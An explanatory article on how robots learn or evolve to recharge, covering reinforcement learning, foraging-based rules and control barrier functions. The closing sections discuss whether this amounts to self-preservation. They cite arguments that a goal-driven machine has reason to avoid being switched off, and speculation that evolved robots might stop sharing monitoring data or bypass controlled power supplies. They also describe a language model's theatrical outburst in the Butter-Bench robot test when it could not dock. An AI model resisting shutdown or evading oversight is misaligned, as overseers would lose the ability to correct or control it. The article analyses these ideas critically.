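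A robot with several needs can learn either one set of value estimates covering all of them or a separate set for each drive, using the set for whichever drive is strongest. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) traces the second option to Konidaris and Barto. Separate sets are easier to learn because each covers fewer situations, but a robot that follows only its strongest drive can miss the chance to cool its motors on the way to the charger. In a more recent simulation by Dulberg and colleagues, sub-agents each learned to satisfy one need and then competed to choose the next action. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports that this arrangement seemed to improve efficiency in complex surroundings.

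Scarcity can also lead agents to plan ahead without being programmed to. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) simulated agents that had to meet several growing needs from resources spread around their surroundings. The agents were penalized for unmet needs and for moving. When resources were sparse, they stocked up in advance. In the two-dimensional version, an evolutionary algorithm set the weights of the agents' neural networks, so a drive can serve as a fitness function as well as a reward.

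*Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) compares a more flexible controller with a threshold rule. The robot had to keep both its charge and its temperature within limits, and the charger and the warm area were in different places. The flexible controller used earlier experiences to choose what to do next, without a reward based on drives. It consistently did better in a survival task than the same system with a simple threshold. This result is weaker evidence against thresholds in general if the researchers set this one poorly. A threshold based on the energy needed for the trip home, like the one Wawerla and Vaughan calculated, would have been harder to beat.

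### Larger networks, mostly in simulation

Naoto Yoshida, now at Kyoto University, and colleagues in Japan have done much of the work on applying this kind of reward to agents with complicated bodies. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, point out that earlier studies had dealt only with small problems. They used larger neural networks so that agents could learn from many sensor readings and control their motors continuously, instead of choosing from a short list of actions. Homeostasis means keeping the body's internal state stable.

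*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports that when Yoshida's group gave agents a simple reward for capturing food, the agents did not learn to keep their internal state stable. This finding supports basing the reward on a deficit, because an agent that earns the same reward for every item has no incentive to stop when it is full.

*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared some of the ways to turn a drive into a reward. Keramati and Gutkin's definition, in which the reward is the fall in the drive, worked best. Agents trained with it learned adaptive behaviour starting from low-level control of their motors.

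A simple calculation suggests one advantage of rewarding the agent for a fall in the drive, D, over penalising it at every step by the current value of D. Suppose a robot could keep its battery at half charge indefinitely, with D at 0.25. With a discount rate of 0.9, the penalties would add up to −2.5. If the robot ran its battery flat at the next step and the trial ended there, it would receive a single penalty of −1, so the program would learn to run the battery flat. When the reward is the fall in D, staying at half charge gives zero and running flat gives −0.75, so running flat is the worse option. A designer using the step-by-step penalty could get the same result by adding a large penalty for an empty battery.

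These results come from simulation. Yoshida's report in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, describes the group's earlier work with large networks as basic simulation studies. The main exception is *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis* (2024) by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues cite it as evidence that this kind of learning is robust and can work in real-world systems. They don't report how long the robot kept itself going, whether its battery was real, or how it coped with a moved charger, which makes the claim hard to compare with the Khepera and Cyber Rodent experiments.

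### Running flat before learning anything

Rewards based on battery level mislead a robot that starts with no knowledge of the charger. Suppose standing still uses 0.005 of a full charge per step and driving uses 0.025. At half charge, each step lowers the reward by about 0.005 if the robot stands still and about 0.026 if it drives. Until the robot finds the charger, driving therefore seems about five times as bad as standing still, and the robot may learn to stand still until its battery is empty. If it does explore, its random movements may drain the battery before it reaches the charger, and the trial ends without the robot ever experiencing a recharge.

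Keramati and Gutkin studied a related problem in animals, which cannot safely learn by trial and error that an extreme body temperature is fatal. They simulated an agent that could raise or lower one internal quantity by one unit at a time and knew nothing about the consequences. It started 30 units from the desired level and never went more than 40 units from that level in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that each ran for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units.

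These agents stayed within bounds because a long run of steps in the wrong direction is unlikely. At first an agent is equally likely to step in either direction, so the probability of five wrong steps in a row is about 3 per cent. An agent usually steps back before it has gone far, and by then it has learned that the outward step left it worse off. The result was the same when Keramati and Gutkin changed the starting level, the amount of exploration and the discount rate.

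The simulated agent could undo a mistake with one step in the opposite direction, but a robot loses charge at every step and can regain it only at the charger. A robot 20 steps from the charger has to make the whole trip correctly before its charge rises. The simulation is therefore encouraging for temperature control, where a robot can often correct an error on the spot, but not for recharging.

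Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that having several needs makes exploration harder than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because an agent that has found water must keep going back to it while it looks for food. They suggest having the program learn a model of its surroundings and plan with it, but expect such methods to need changes because the value of a reward depends on the agent's internal state. They also propose giving the program part of the model at the start. A robot's designer usually knows how fast the battery drains, so the program would only have to learn where the charger is. The Lausanne robot, by contrast, had to evolve its use of the battery reading and its response to the lamp together.

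The review also suggests adding a reward for visiting unfamiliar places, which would counteract the lesson that driving is bad. But this reward could also lead the robot too far from the charger to get back. Uchibe and Doya's method for the Cyber Rodents addresses the conflict between exploring and recharging more directly, by treating recharging as a requirement the robot must meet while pursuing other rewards.

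Yoshida trained an agent to maximise its probability of surviving for several steps, rather than to reduce a deficit. He and colleagues also tried to speed up learning by letting the agent's internal state switch it gradually between behaviours. *CTCS-HRRL* mentions both methods but doesn't report how many robots or agents they kept from dying early.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by training the robot in simulation, where an empty battery does no harm, and then transferring what it learned to a real machine, but this reintroduces the reality gap, the mismatch between simulation and the real world.

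### Energy as a cost on real robots

In most reinforcement learning on real robots today, the robot learns to save energy but has no way to replace it. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) explains that designers typically subtract a penalty for the force or work of the joints from the reward. If the penalty is too large, the robot may save energy by failing at its task.

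The paper's method removes this conflict at each learning step. The program works out which change to the controller would save the most energy, then discards the part of that change that would affect the task reward. Uchibe and Doya protected their survival constraints in a similar way. On the benchmark tasks, the method cut energy use by an average of 64 per cent compared with training that ignored energy. The researchers also transferred a controller to a real robot and improved its battery life, though such a robot still stops when its battery is empty.

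In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) apply reinforcement learning to the second need in the example above. Their controller for the Unitree A1 receives the motor temperatures as inputs, and its reward discourages exceeding a temperature limit. The real robot kept going for 27 minutes with this controller, compared with 7 with an ordinary one. The robot could affect its motor temperatures immediately by walking differently, so it didn't face the long, unrewarded search that makes recharging hard to learn.

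Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to warehouse robots' charging decisions. *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions* (2025) examines how the choice of reward and available actions affects the result.

### Shifting behaviour without a reward

A robot can also use its charge level to change its behaviour without learning from a reward. In *Homeostatic robot control using simple neuromodulatory techniques* (2017), Finnis trained neural networks on examples of two behaviours and then let a simulated battery shift the robot between them. The robot cannot run flat during learning, because it is trained before it has a battery to manage.

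The examples came from two hand-written controllers in a simulator. One wandered around and avoided walls using sonar. The other drove towards a light and stopped when it was bright enough. Finnis recorded 200,000 moments of driving for each network. Training then adjusted each network's weights until its wheel speeds resembled those in the recordings.

In the design that interested Finnis most, called UESMANN, the charge changes the strength of every connection. A signal h equals 1 minus the charge, and each neuron computes

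output = sigmoid(constant + (1 + h) × weighted sum of inputs)

When the battery is full, h is 0 and the weights have their normal values, but as the battery empties h rises to 1, which doubles all the weights. The constants stay the same, so each neuron's weighted sum has more influence relative to its constant. For example, if a neuron's constant is 1 and its weighted sum is −0.8 with a full battery, its output is 0.55. With an empty battery, the same inputs give a sum of −1.6 and an output of 0.35. Training produced a single set of weights that made the robot wander at normal strength and seek light at double strength.

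Finnis compared this with two other designs. One used a separate network for each behaviour and mixed their wheel speeds in proportion to the charge. The other used one network with h as an extra input. He trained ten networks of each kind and picked the best in simulation for a test on a real Pioneer 2DX, a wheeled robot with sonar and a 360-degree camera. A 60-watt bulb hung about 1.5 metres above the floor, and the simulated battery charged faster in brighter light.

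The network with the best score in simulation, one of those that received h as an input, failed on the real robot. It responded to the sonar very late, which let it travel far in simulation. But the real sonar was noisy, and the robot kept running into the mesh around the arena. Finnis abandoned this network after eight runs and used the second-best one that received h.

The remaining tests varied the robot's starting direction and how fast the battery charged. The higher rate was 20 per cent above the lower one. Each figure is the average survival time in seconds over five runs, with a limit of 1,000:

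| Starting direction and charging rate | Two networks mixed | h as an extra input | Weights scaled by h (UESMANN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the light, lower rate | 701 | 1,000 | 927 |
| Towards the light, higher rate | 544 | 481 | 895 |
| Into the dark, lower rate | 123 | 112 | 117 |
| Into the dark, higher rate | 989 | 154 | 340 |
| Average | 589 | 437 | 570 |

At the lower charging rate, all 15 runs that started into the dark ended within about two minutes because every network turned back too late. At the higher rate, the mixed networks nearly always lasted the full time when they started in the same direction. The difference between the two rates was small, so these robots had little margin for error.

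Faster charging did not always help. When the robot started towards the light, all three designs survived for less time on average at the higher rate, although the drop for UESMANN was small. Many runs with h as an extra input ended in the mesh. With the mixed networks, the robot tended to follow the same track each time, and from this starting direction the track led it into the dark area, from which it could not return.

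UESMANN took more varied routes. As the charge fell, it switched repeatedly between wandering and light-seeking before settling on the light. The Pioneer had a mechanical fault that kept it driving straight until the requested wheel speeds differed by about 0.3, and the sharper changes overcame that lag. In one run, the robot reached the far corner, stopped, and gained enough charge from the dim light there to drive back.

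Finnis notes that it would be easy to change when the robot turns back by changing how h depends on the charge. For instance, if h were the square root of 1 minus the charge, it would reach 0.5 with the battery three-quarters full instead of half full. The robot would start for home sooner, but the designer would have to work out how much sooner it should leave for each arena and charger.

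## Do working robots use learned recharging or fixed rules?

Most working robots, such as robot vacuum cleaners, follow recharging rules that engineers wrote. In 2008, Wawerla and Vaughan described a fixed charge threshold as a standard approach in commercial robots. Learning looks more promising for planning, where a program has to fit charging stops into a long job, but the main results come from simulation.

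### Robots that change their own batteries

Some newer robots replace the battery instead of waiting for it to charge. UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen, announced in July 2025 that its humanoid Walker S2 would do this in three minutes without human help (Lin, *Meet Walker S2*, 2025). The robot has two batteries and can run on one, so it stays on while its arms exchange the other.

UBTECH says the robot monitors its batteries in real time and chooses between swapping and charging them based on the priority of its tasks. The company does not say whether engineers programmed a rule for this choice or the robot learned it. It describes only the stereo vision system, which estimates depth, as deep learning.

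Swapping batteries takes much less time than charging them. If a robot works for two hours on a battery, a three-minute swap takes up about 2 per cent of its time, whereas a 90-minute charge would take up 43 per cent. But the robot has to handle a battery precisely, which is harder than parking on a pair of contacts.

AAP's *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*, a company press release from November 2025, puts orders at more than 800 million yuan. But MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies have so far gone no further than pilots and concept tests. It adds that Airbus, which agreed in 2026 to buy Walker S2s, calls its own project an early test. Sales are not evidence of reliability. A factory would need to know how often a battery swap fails over months of shifts, because one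 dropped battery could stop the robot.

### The simplest safe rule

The threshold that Wawerla and Vaughan calculated is the energy needed for the trip back. With a margin for delays, the robot should go back when

remaining energy ≤ margin × power × distance ÷ speed.

A robot that uses 20 watts and drives at 0.5 metres per second takes 600 seconds to reach a charger 300 metres away. The trip uses 20 × 600 = 12,000 joules, or 3.3 watt-hours. With a twofold margin, the robot sets off for the charger when it has 6.7 watt-hours left.

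That margin is enough if the robot has to drive at half speed, use twice the power or make a 300-metre detour, but not if two of these happen at once. It leaves 3.3 watt-hours unused per charge, which could have powered 10 minutes of work. The evolved Khepera kept almost no reserve.

An engineer who doesn't want the robot to recalculate can set one fixed threshold, high enough for it to return from the furthest point it will visit. This is safe but wastes working time. At 30 metres from the charger, the robot in the example needs only 0.67 watt-hours to return, including the margin. If it turns back at 6.7 watt-hours, it loses 18 minutes of work.

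Both versions depend on the battery gauge. If the gauge on a 100 watt-hour battery read 7 watt-hours too high, the robot would use up its whole reserve and stop before it turned back.

### Choosing the best moment to recharge

A safe threshold can still be inefficient. If a robot is about to pass close to its charger, it may save time by stopping there with the battery half full instead of making a special trip later. *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (Wawerla, 2010) describes a method for finding such opportunities. Wawerla and Vaughan took it from foraging theory, the branch of biology that works out which foods an animal should accept to gain energy fastest.

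Their example was a robot boat that has to visit a long series of sampling points in a fixed order. It can recharge at one station, or stop anywhere and charge more slowly from solar cells. At each point, the program looks ahead along the route as far as the remaining charge will last. For every leg, it calculates how fast the robot would gain energy by going to the charger on that leg:

rate of gain = (energy from charging − extra energy for the detour) ÷ (charging time + detour time)

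The robot recharges now if the rate is highest for the leg it is about to start and better than solar charging. Otherwise, it drives to the next point and repeats the calculation.

Suppose the charger supplies 2 amperes and driving also draws 2. If the robot goes to the charger now, it will need 1,800 seconds of charging and a 100-second detour, so its average net gain will be (3,600 − 200) ÷ 1,900 = 1.79 amperes. If it waits until the next leg, it will need 2,000 seconds of charging and a 20-second detour, which gives (4,000 − 40) ÷ 2,020 = 1.96 amperes, so it should wait. If the next detour took 300 seconds instead, the gain from waiting would be 1.48 amperes, and the robot should go now.

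In simulation, Wawerla compared this method with a fixed and an adaptive recharging threshold. The fixed threshold left enough charge to reach the charger from the furthest point. With the adaptive threshold, the robot checked before each leg whether it could reach the next point and still get from there to the charger. For short routes, a computer could also find the best plan by trying every combination of stops.

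| Method | Time for one five-point example | Average extra time over the best plan, 20 points | The same, with errors in the estimated cost of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 6,955 seconds | 47.5% | 70.6% |
| Adaptive threshold | 5,742 seconds | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Highest rate of gain | 4,544 seconds | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Best possible plan | 4,446 seconds | 0% | 0% |

The 20-point figures are averages over 83,300 trials, covering 50 random layouts and many combinations of battery size and current. In the last column, the cost estimates were wrong by up to 70 per cent. With 1,000 points, nobody can calculate the best plan, because the number of possible plans doubles with each point. On those routes, the fixed threshold took about 56 per cent longer than the foraging method, and the adaptive threshold took about 15 per cent longer.

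These results are less reassuring for an ordinary robot, which has no solar cells. When the simulated robot misjudged a trip, it lost time while it stopped to charge in the sun, but without solar cells it would have been stranded. A designer would have to combine the method with a margin like the one above, which would remove some of the method's advantage.

In one of Wawerla and Vaughan's simulations of work that loses value with delay, the value halved about every 39 minutes. A full charge took 84 minutes, but the robot got the most value by charging for about 20 minutes in each cycle. For a job done only once, the best charging time was 48 minutes. If the work lost no value with delay, the robot should charge fully. Swapping batteries removes this decision, since a full battery takes no longer to fit than a half-full one.

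If the work loses value fast enough, as it might in a rescue, the robot earns the most reward by spending its last energy on the job instead of returning to recharge. In the researchers' example, this happened when the value halved in less than about five and a half minutes. Their calculation counts only the reward for work, so the threshold would be different for an owner who also had to pay for a replacement robot.

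### A limit built into every movement

A threshold switches the robot from working to returning. Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, instead correct the robot's movement continuously. At each moment the controller for the job proposes a velocity, û. The program then gives the robot the velocity u that solves

minimise ‖u − û‖², while keeping the battery's energy E between a minimum and a maximum.

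When the robot has plenty of charge, u and û are the same and it does its job. As the battery runs down, u and û diverge and the robot moves towards a charger.

The program has to turn a limit on future charge into a limit on present velocity. It does this with a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the robot is from breaking the limit. Considering only the minimum, a simple choice is h = E − E_min, with the requirement that

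rate of change of h ≥ −γh.

Suppose the minimum charge is 0.2 and γ is 0.01 per second. At a charge of 0.7, the battery may drain by up to 0.005 per second. At 0.3 it may drain by up to 0.001 per second, and at 0.2 it must not drain at all.

Notomista and Egerstedt's model assumes that the battery always drains as fast as it would at full power, so the robot can't meet this requirement by driving more slowly. Its velocity matters only because it determines when the robot reaches a charger. They therefore add a second requirement. The slack left in the first requirement, h₂ = (rate of change of h) + γh, may also shrink only in proportion to its size. This second requirement limits the velocity directly and moves the robot towards the charger before the first one fails.

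Assuming full power also leaves a safety margin. If the robot in the earlier example could draw at most 40 watts but usually drew 20, the program would estimate that every trip takes twice as much energy as it normally does.

These limits alone would let a robot leave the charger too early. Notomista and Egerstedt add a softer requirement to charge fully and give it more weight once charging has begun, so the robot works until its charge is near the minimum and recharges until it is near the maximum. This is much like the two switching levels that evolved in Godzik's supervisor.

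In a test of the method, seven real wheeled robots had to spread out and watch a floor of 4.5 by 3.5 metres, with wireless chargers along one edge. The measured battery levels of all seven stayed within the limits, but the robots watched the floor less well whenever some left to charge. Unlike the Khepera experiments, this one used real batteries, although with wireless charging the robots didn't have to line up metal contacts.

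The method comes with a mathematical proof that the charge stays within its limits, provided that the models of the robot's movement and charging are right, the real drain is no faster than the assumed worst case, and some possible velocity satisfies the requirements at every moment. The last condition can fail far from any charger. The program represents each charger as a bump on a map of charging power, and the slope of the bump guides the robot. Where the map is almost flat, no velocity makes much difference to the calculation. A wall in front of the charger could also block a robot that only follows the slope.

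*Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) replaces the slope with a path to the charger. A reference point moves along the path towards the charger as the robot's energy falls, and another requirement keeps the robot close to that point. This works better in a building with walls, but the guarantee still depends on a model of how the robot moves and uses power.

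A robot that shares a charger may also return in time but find it occupied. *meSch* (2024) coordinates the robots so that only one returns at a time, even when the charging station moves. Wawerla describes an earlier experiment in which robots that could not communicate recharged whenever they found the station free. All of them kept running, but conflicts were rare because the robots could work for eight times as long as they charged.

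### A drone that learned when to land

Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Recharge*, used reinforcement learning to train a simulated drone to view every target area on a map with its camera and then land, in as few steps as possible. The maps were grids of 32 to 50 cells on each side. The battery lasted 100 steps, and each step spent charging in a landing zone restored enough charge for two more.

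The hard part is dividing the job between flights. If the drone misses a small patch, it may need an extra trip to finish. The learning program therefore has to work out what the drone can cover on this charge and what it should leave for the next.

Before the program chose each move, hand-written code removed every option that would leave the drone too far from a landing zone for its remaining charge, so the program did not have to learn to return in time. This is the simple return rule with no margin. The drone received a reward of 0.01 for each new target cell it saw and a penalty of 0.02 at every step. Unlike a robot with a drive-based reward, it received nothing for charging, and it learned to recharge only because it could not finish the job otherwise.

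Theile and colleagues also trained drones without this protection. They counted running out of power in the air as a crash and gave each crash a penalty of 5. With no moves removed, two of three drones learned never to take off, and the third flew out, covered what it could and never came back. When the code removed only moves that were impossible or led straight into a forbidden cell, the drones completed 90 to 95 per cent of their tasks and crashed in the rest, even after 120 million steps of training.

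As with a step-by-step penalty for a low battery, the small penalties could add up until crashing became the best choice. An endless series of them totals 2 at a discount rate of 0.99, which is less than the penalty for a crash, but 20 at a rate of 0.999. Theile and colleagues found this behaviour when they raised the discount rate during training. The higher rate otherwise helped the drones plan further ahead.

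With the full protection, drones trained on a single map completed every task on it, although the target areas were new each time. They used 24 to 31 per cent fewer steps than a hand-written greedy rule that sent the drone to the nearest useful cell from which it could still return. Other maps were harder for them. The table compares drones trained on ten maps with drones trained on only one of the ten, which has a castle-shaped obstacle. The step counts are relative to the greedy rule.

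| Test map | Trained on the castle map only | Trained on ten maps |
|---|---|---|
| Castle map | 100% solved, 24% fewer steps | 100% solved, 11% fewer steps |
| Castle map with an extra entrance | 100% solved, 16% fewer steps | 100% solved, 7% fewer steps |
| Easy map, new to both | 85% solved, 24% more steps | 99% solved, 2% fewer steps |
| Hard map, new to both | 9% solved | 35% solved, 22% more steps |

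The specialist drones never used the extra entrance and kept flying their old route. Drones following the greedy rule took this shortcut immediately, and those trained on ten maps sometimes took it.

When the drone failed to solve a task, it was not lost, because the code still removed unsafe moves. It kept returning and recharging until time ran out. In some runs it repeatedly took off, landed and recharged because everything it could observe was the same each time. When Theile and colleagues gave the drone a fading record of where it had been, drones trained on three maps solved 27.5 per cent of tasks on the hard map, up from 9.3 per cent.

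A learned planner can fail on a familiar map that has been rotated. *Equivariant Ensembles and Regularization for Reinforcement Learning in Map-based Path Planning* (2024), a follow-up on the same task, reports that drones trained on ten maps in one orientation solved every task on those maps, but only 58 per cent when the maps were rotated. Training on all four rotations, or averaging the network's choices over them, restored the score to 100 per cent. On ten new maps, the drones trained on one orientation covered 71 per cent of the targets and the best version covered 86 per cent. The return rule needs no such training, because rotating a map does not change the distances on it.

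### When learning is worth the trouble

Learning seems most useful when a robot repeats a complicated job in a place that rarely changes, such as inspecting the same site every day. The time saved by shorter missions could, over thousands of them, make up for the training, which took Theile and colleagues about four days on one powerful graphics processor. A robot that shuttles between one work site and one charger has little to learn, because the best time to leave follows from the energy the trip takes.

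The size of the benefit is still uncertain. Theile and colleagues compared their drones with a greedy rule because no published method fitted the task directly. On Wawerla's boat, a better hand-written rule that looked ahead along the route removed nearly all of the 47.5 per cent of time wasted under the fixed threshold. The boat's task was simpler because the order of the points was already settled, so a similar rule might help a drone less. Until someone tests such a rule on the drone's maps, the 24 to 31 per cent saving shows only that learning beats a short-sighted rule.

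If a robot learns the whole behaviour, its designer can't be sure it will come back. A drone that crashes on one mission in 10 or 20 is useless to most owners, however efficient its other flights are. Keeping the return rule outside the learned part avoids this. Notomista and Egerstedt's method could do the same for a wheeled robot, because it accepts proposed velocities from any controller. The learned part can still waste time or leave the job unfinished, but it can't override the limit on charge.

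The limit still has to suit the real machine. The simulated drone used exactly one unit of charge per step, but a real one uses more in a headwind. With no margin, a drone with 100 steps of charge can fly about 50 cells out and return to the same landing zone. If it must reserve twice the charge needed for the return, it has to turn back after 33 cells, which cuts the area it can reach by more than half.

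## Is evolved or learned recharging a form of self-preservation?

A robot vacuum cleaner that drives to its dock at a fixed charge keeps itself running, but few people would say that it wants to. The question is harder for evolved and learned robots, because nobody wrote the rule they follow. "Self-preservation" can stand for any of four claims, and each needs different evidence:

1. **The behaviour keeps the robot running.** Researchers only have to compare how long the robot runs with the behaviour and without it.
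2. **The behaviour exists because it keeps the robot running.** This is a claim about history. It needs a record of the selection or learning that produced the behaviour, and ideally a comparison run in which recharging brings no advantage.
3. **The robot represents its own charge and acts on it.** Researchers have to change the charge reading, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes.
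4. **The robot values continuing to run.** The robot would have to try other means when the usual one fails, guard against threats other than an empty battery, or give up other rewards to keep going.

The claims about running time and charge are already true of an ordinary vacuum cleaner with a battery gauge, so neither is much evidence of what a machine wants.

### What the Khepera and the Cyber Rodents show

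By recharging, the Khepera's best controllers drove three times as long as one that never recharged. Because the battery was simulated, this lengthened a controller's turn at driving without making the robot itself last longer. Selection favoured longer turns only because they gave a controller more time to score.

The tests with a full and a nearly empty battery are good evidence that the robot responded to its battery level. But a robot can respond to a low reading without representing what happens when the reading reaches zero.

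Nothing suggests that the Khepera valued continuing to run. When Floreano disabled the charger or moved the lamp, the robot stayed where it couldn't recharge until its battery ran out. It had too little charge left to try much else, so those tests alone can't settle the question. The computer also ended every turn at 150 steps, however full the battery was. The robot couldn't sense or postpone this limit, so it had no opportunity to resist being stopped.

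The Cyber Rodents, including three real ones in the 2008 experiment on intrinsic rewards, also kept themselves running by foraging. They learned to forage because the designers chose to reward them for capturing battery packs. If the designers had rewarded touching a red ball instead, the same program would have learned to touch the ball while its battery ran down. However, in the experiments where charge improved a robot's chance of having offspring, selection favoured staying charged.

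The simulated trackers, which waited for partners only when their batteries were full enough, also acted on their charge.

These robots' "value estimates" predict rewards for capturing battery packs and for mating. None of them represents continuing to run. If a faulty pack gave the usual reward but no charge, the program would still rate it highly, and a robot that ran out of power as a result would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

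### Did the robot create the goal itself?

Floreano and Mondada call homing a sub-goal "created by the agent itself". In their view, the fitness function was only a general survival criterion, and the robot's interactions with its environment turned it into specific demands.

The obvious reply is that selection created the habit and the robot only carries it out. The computer added up the score and never passed it to the network, so the robot could not have chosen homing as a way to raise it. The network's weights were also fixed, so only the population changed over the ten days. Similarly, a newly hatched sea turtle crawls towards the brightest part of the horizon, which normally leads it to the sea, but a street lamp can lead it inland.

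In the ordinary sense, an agent adopts a sub-goal because it expects this to serve a further goal, and drops it when it no longer expects that. A robot with homing as a sub-goal should therefore leave a dead charger and look elsewhere, while one carrying out an evolved habit should stay. The Khepera stayed, which supports the reply, although it had few steps left in which to do anything else.

Floreano later described the abilities more mildly, saying they "can be seen as" sub-goals that serve the final goal set out in the fitness function. On this reading, the final goal belongs to the people who wrote the function, and much of the disagreement is about words, since both sides accept that evolution found the homing behavior and that nobody programmed it.

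Floreano and Mondada use the word "planning" for the changes in the robot's path and neural activity as its battery ran down. Planning in the stricter sense means predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing among them, and no test showed the robot doing that.

The Cyber Rodents come closer to making their own sub-goals, because each robot learned from its own experience which views were worth approaching. The designers had still given each robot the goal of capture.

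### Why staying switched on helps with almost any goal

A robot that plans could come to preserve itself without having evolved to. Suppose it has a job and picks the action it predicts will get the most of the job done. It can't work with a flat battery or after someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent both, even if it doesn't value staying on for its own sake.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's 2008 work for this prediction, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as another theorist of machine self-preservation. Russell's best-known example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so the task alone gives it a reason to avoid that.

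How strong a robot's reason to recharge is depends on its job. In a hypothetical example, a robot has ten parcels to deliver, time for ten deliveries and enough charge for two. Recharging takes as long as one delivery, so it lets the robot deliver nine parcels instead of two. If the robot had only two parcels to deliver, recharging wouldn't help it deliver more.

Staying operational is useful for many goals, but not all. Letting the battery run out can serve a robot's goal better than recharging, as it did for Wawerla and Vaughan's robot when its work was urgent and for the simulated drone that learned never to return.

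The evolved Khepera supports one part of the argument, that staying charged helps with goals that don't include it. Selection has no foresight, yet recharging evolved under a formula that scored only speed and avoiding walls. The support is limited because the score added up over time, so a robot that ran longer could score higher. A few such experiments can't show that staying charged helps with almost any goal.

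They don't support the other part, that a machine would work out for itself that being stopped interferes with its goal. A planner that understood this could apply it to a threat it had never faced, such as a person reaching for the off switch. The Khepera's recharging habit dealt with only one threat, running out of power, which its ancestors had faced thousands of times.

This isn't entirely reassuring, because a behaviour can evolve without any robot planning it or understanding why it is useful. If people regularly switched off some robots before they could reproduce, and a robot's behaviour affected its chance of being switched off, then avoiding being switched off could evolve just as homing did.

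### What researchers say about the risks

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) discuss dangers of this kind in *Robot Evolution*. They focus mainly on robots whose bodies evolve as well as their controllers. A computer mixes or mutates the specifications of parent robots, 3D printers make the body parts, and robot arms add processors, batteries, sensors and motors. Eiben and colleagues call this second-order engineering, because people design the process that designs the robots and have less influence on the result.

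Eiben and colleagues describe three risks. Robots that reproduce quickly could use up space, energy or raw materials. Robots that evolve for a task could develop harmful ways of doing it, such as cutting up car tires to get rubber. Robots could also come to dominate people by being more capable or more consistent, and end up arranging human lives as a parent arranges a child's. Eiben and colleagues stress that robots wouldn't need human-level intelligence to cause the physical harm, and that animal-level intelligence could be enough, particularly in large numbers.

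The recharging experiments have already produced small-scale examples of harmful or useless solutions to a badly described task, such as the Khepera that circled and the simulated one that flicked back and forth on the spot. Uncontrolled multiplication could not have happened in Lausanne, because the computer kept the population at 100 strings of numbers that shared one robot body. Eiben and colleagues offer an analogy for domination but no experimental evidence.

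They propose that robots should reproduce only in central facilities, where people could limit the numbers, test each new robot and shut the process down. They also suggest running simulations to predict how the robots will evolve, and building in values, such as having no wish to reproduce elsewhere. But they warn that evolution could undo any of these measures. A built-in value can mutate like any other feature, so someone would have to check that each new robot still has it. They think robots are very unlikely to find a way to reproduce outside the facility. They think robots are more likely to stop sharing the data people use to monitor them, and suggest a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box.

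They also propose making robots depend on an ingredient whose supply people control. Electricity could be that ingredient if the robots could charge only at certain stations. But selection would favour any robot that found another source, even if nobody rewarded it for doing so.

Eiben and colleagues accept that this may seem far-fetched, but argue that precautions have to come before the technology matures. When they wrote, no 3D printer could produce a complete working robot, and most robot evolution still took place in simulation. They argue from how evolution works in general, which is a reasonable basis for precautions but not for estimating how likely the harm is.

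### A language model that could not dock

The question arises differently with language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they can write about their own survival. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems on practical jobs, put several language models in charge of a real household robot. The robot was a TurtleBot 4, which resembles a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser scanner.

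At each step a model chose a ready-made command, such as driving a set distance, going to a point on the map, taking a photo, sending a message, checking the battery or docking, and existing software carried it out. The models therefore handled planning and judgement but did not control the wheels directly, and they could dock with a single command.

The full job was to "pass the butter". The robot had to go to the kitchen, wait for someone to confirm that the butter was loaded, deliver it, wait for confirmation again, and return to its dock within 15 minutes. Five shorter tasks tested parts of this job, such as finding a package or noticing that the customer had left the desk. Each model tried every task five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web interface, without knowing the layout beforehand.

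| Controller | Full job | Planning a route in short stages | Average over all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 40% | 60% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 0% | 20% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 40% | 0% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 95% |

With five attempts per task, one success more or less changes a score by 20 points, so the order of the better models means little. Sharrock and colleagues attributed even Claude Opus 4.1's 60 per cent for route planning to luck, because failed attempts happened to carry the robot around a corner.

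The best-known episode comes from early development and involves Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model that is not in the table. The model had been told to redock, but the battery was running down and the dock was not working. At first it sensibly reported that docking had timed out with the battery at 19 per cent, and suggested that someone check the dock's power and clear any obstacles. As the instruction to redock kept coming, the model eventually produced pages of theatrical text, including an announcement that the system had achieved consciousness and "chosen chaos", notes from a therapy session about "docking anxiety", and a musical about failing to dock.

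Its actions were much less dramatic. The published log describes failed docking attempts, battery checks and requests for help, but no attempt to find another power source, bargain for a repair or disobey. The number of docking attempts is also uncertain. The musical mentions 25, but it gives the same voltage and current, to two decimal places, as the reply to the second attempt. Those values would normally change over that time in a battery in use, so the model may have been copying old figures instead of taking new readings.

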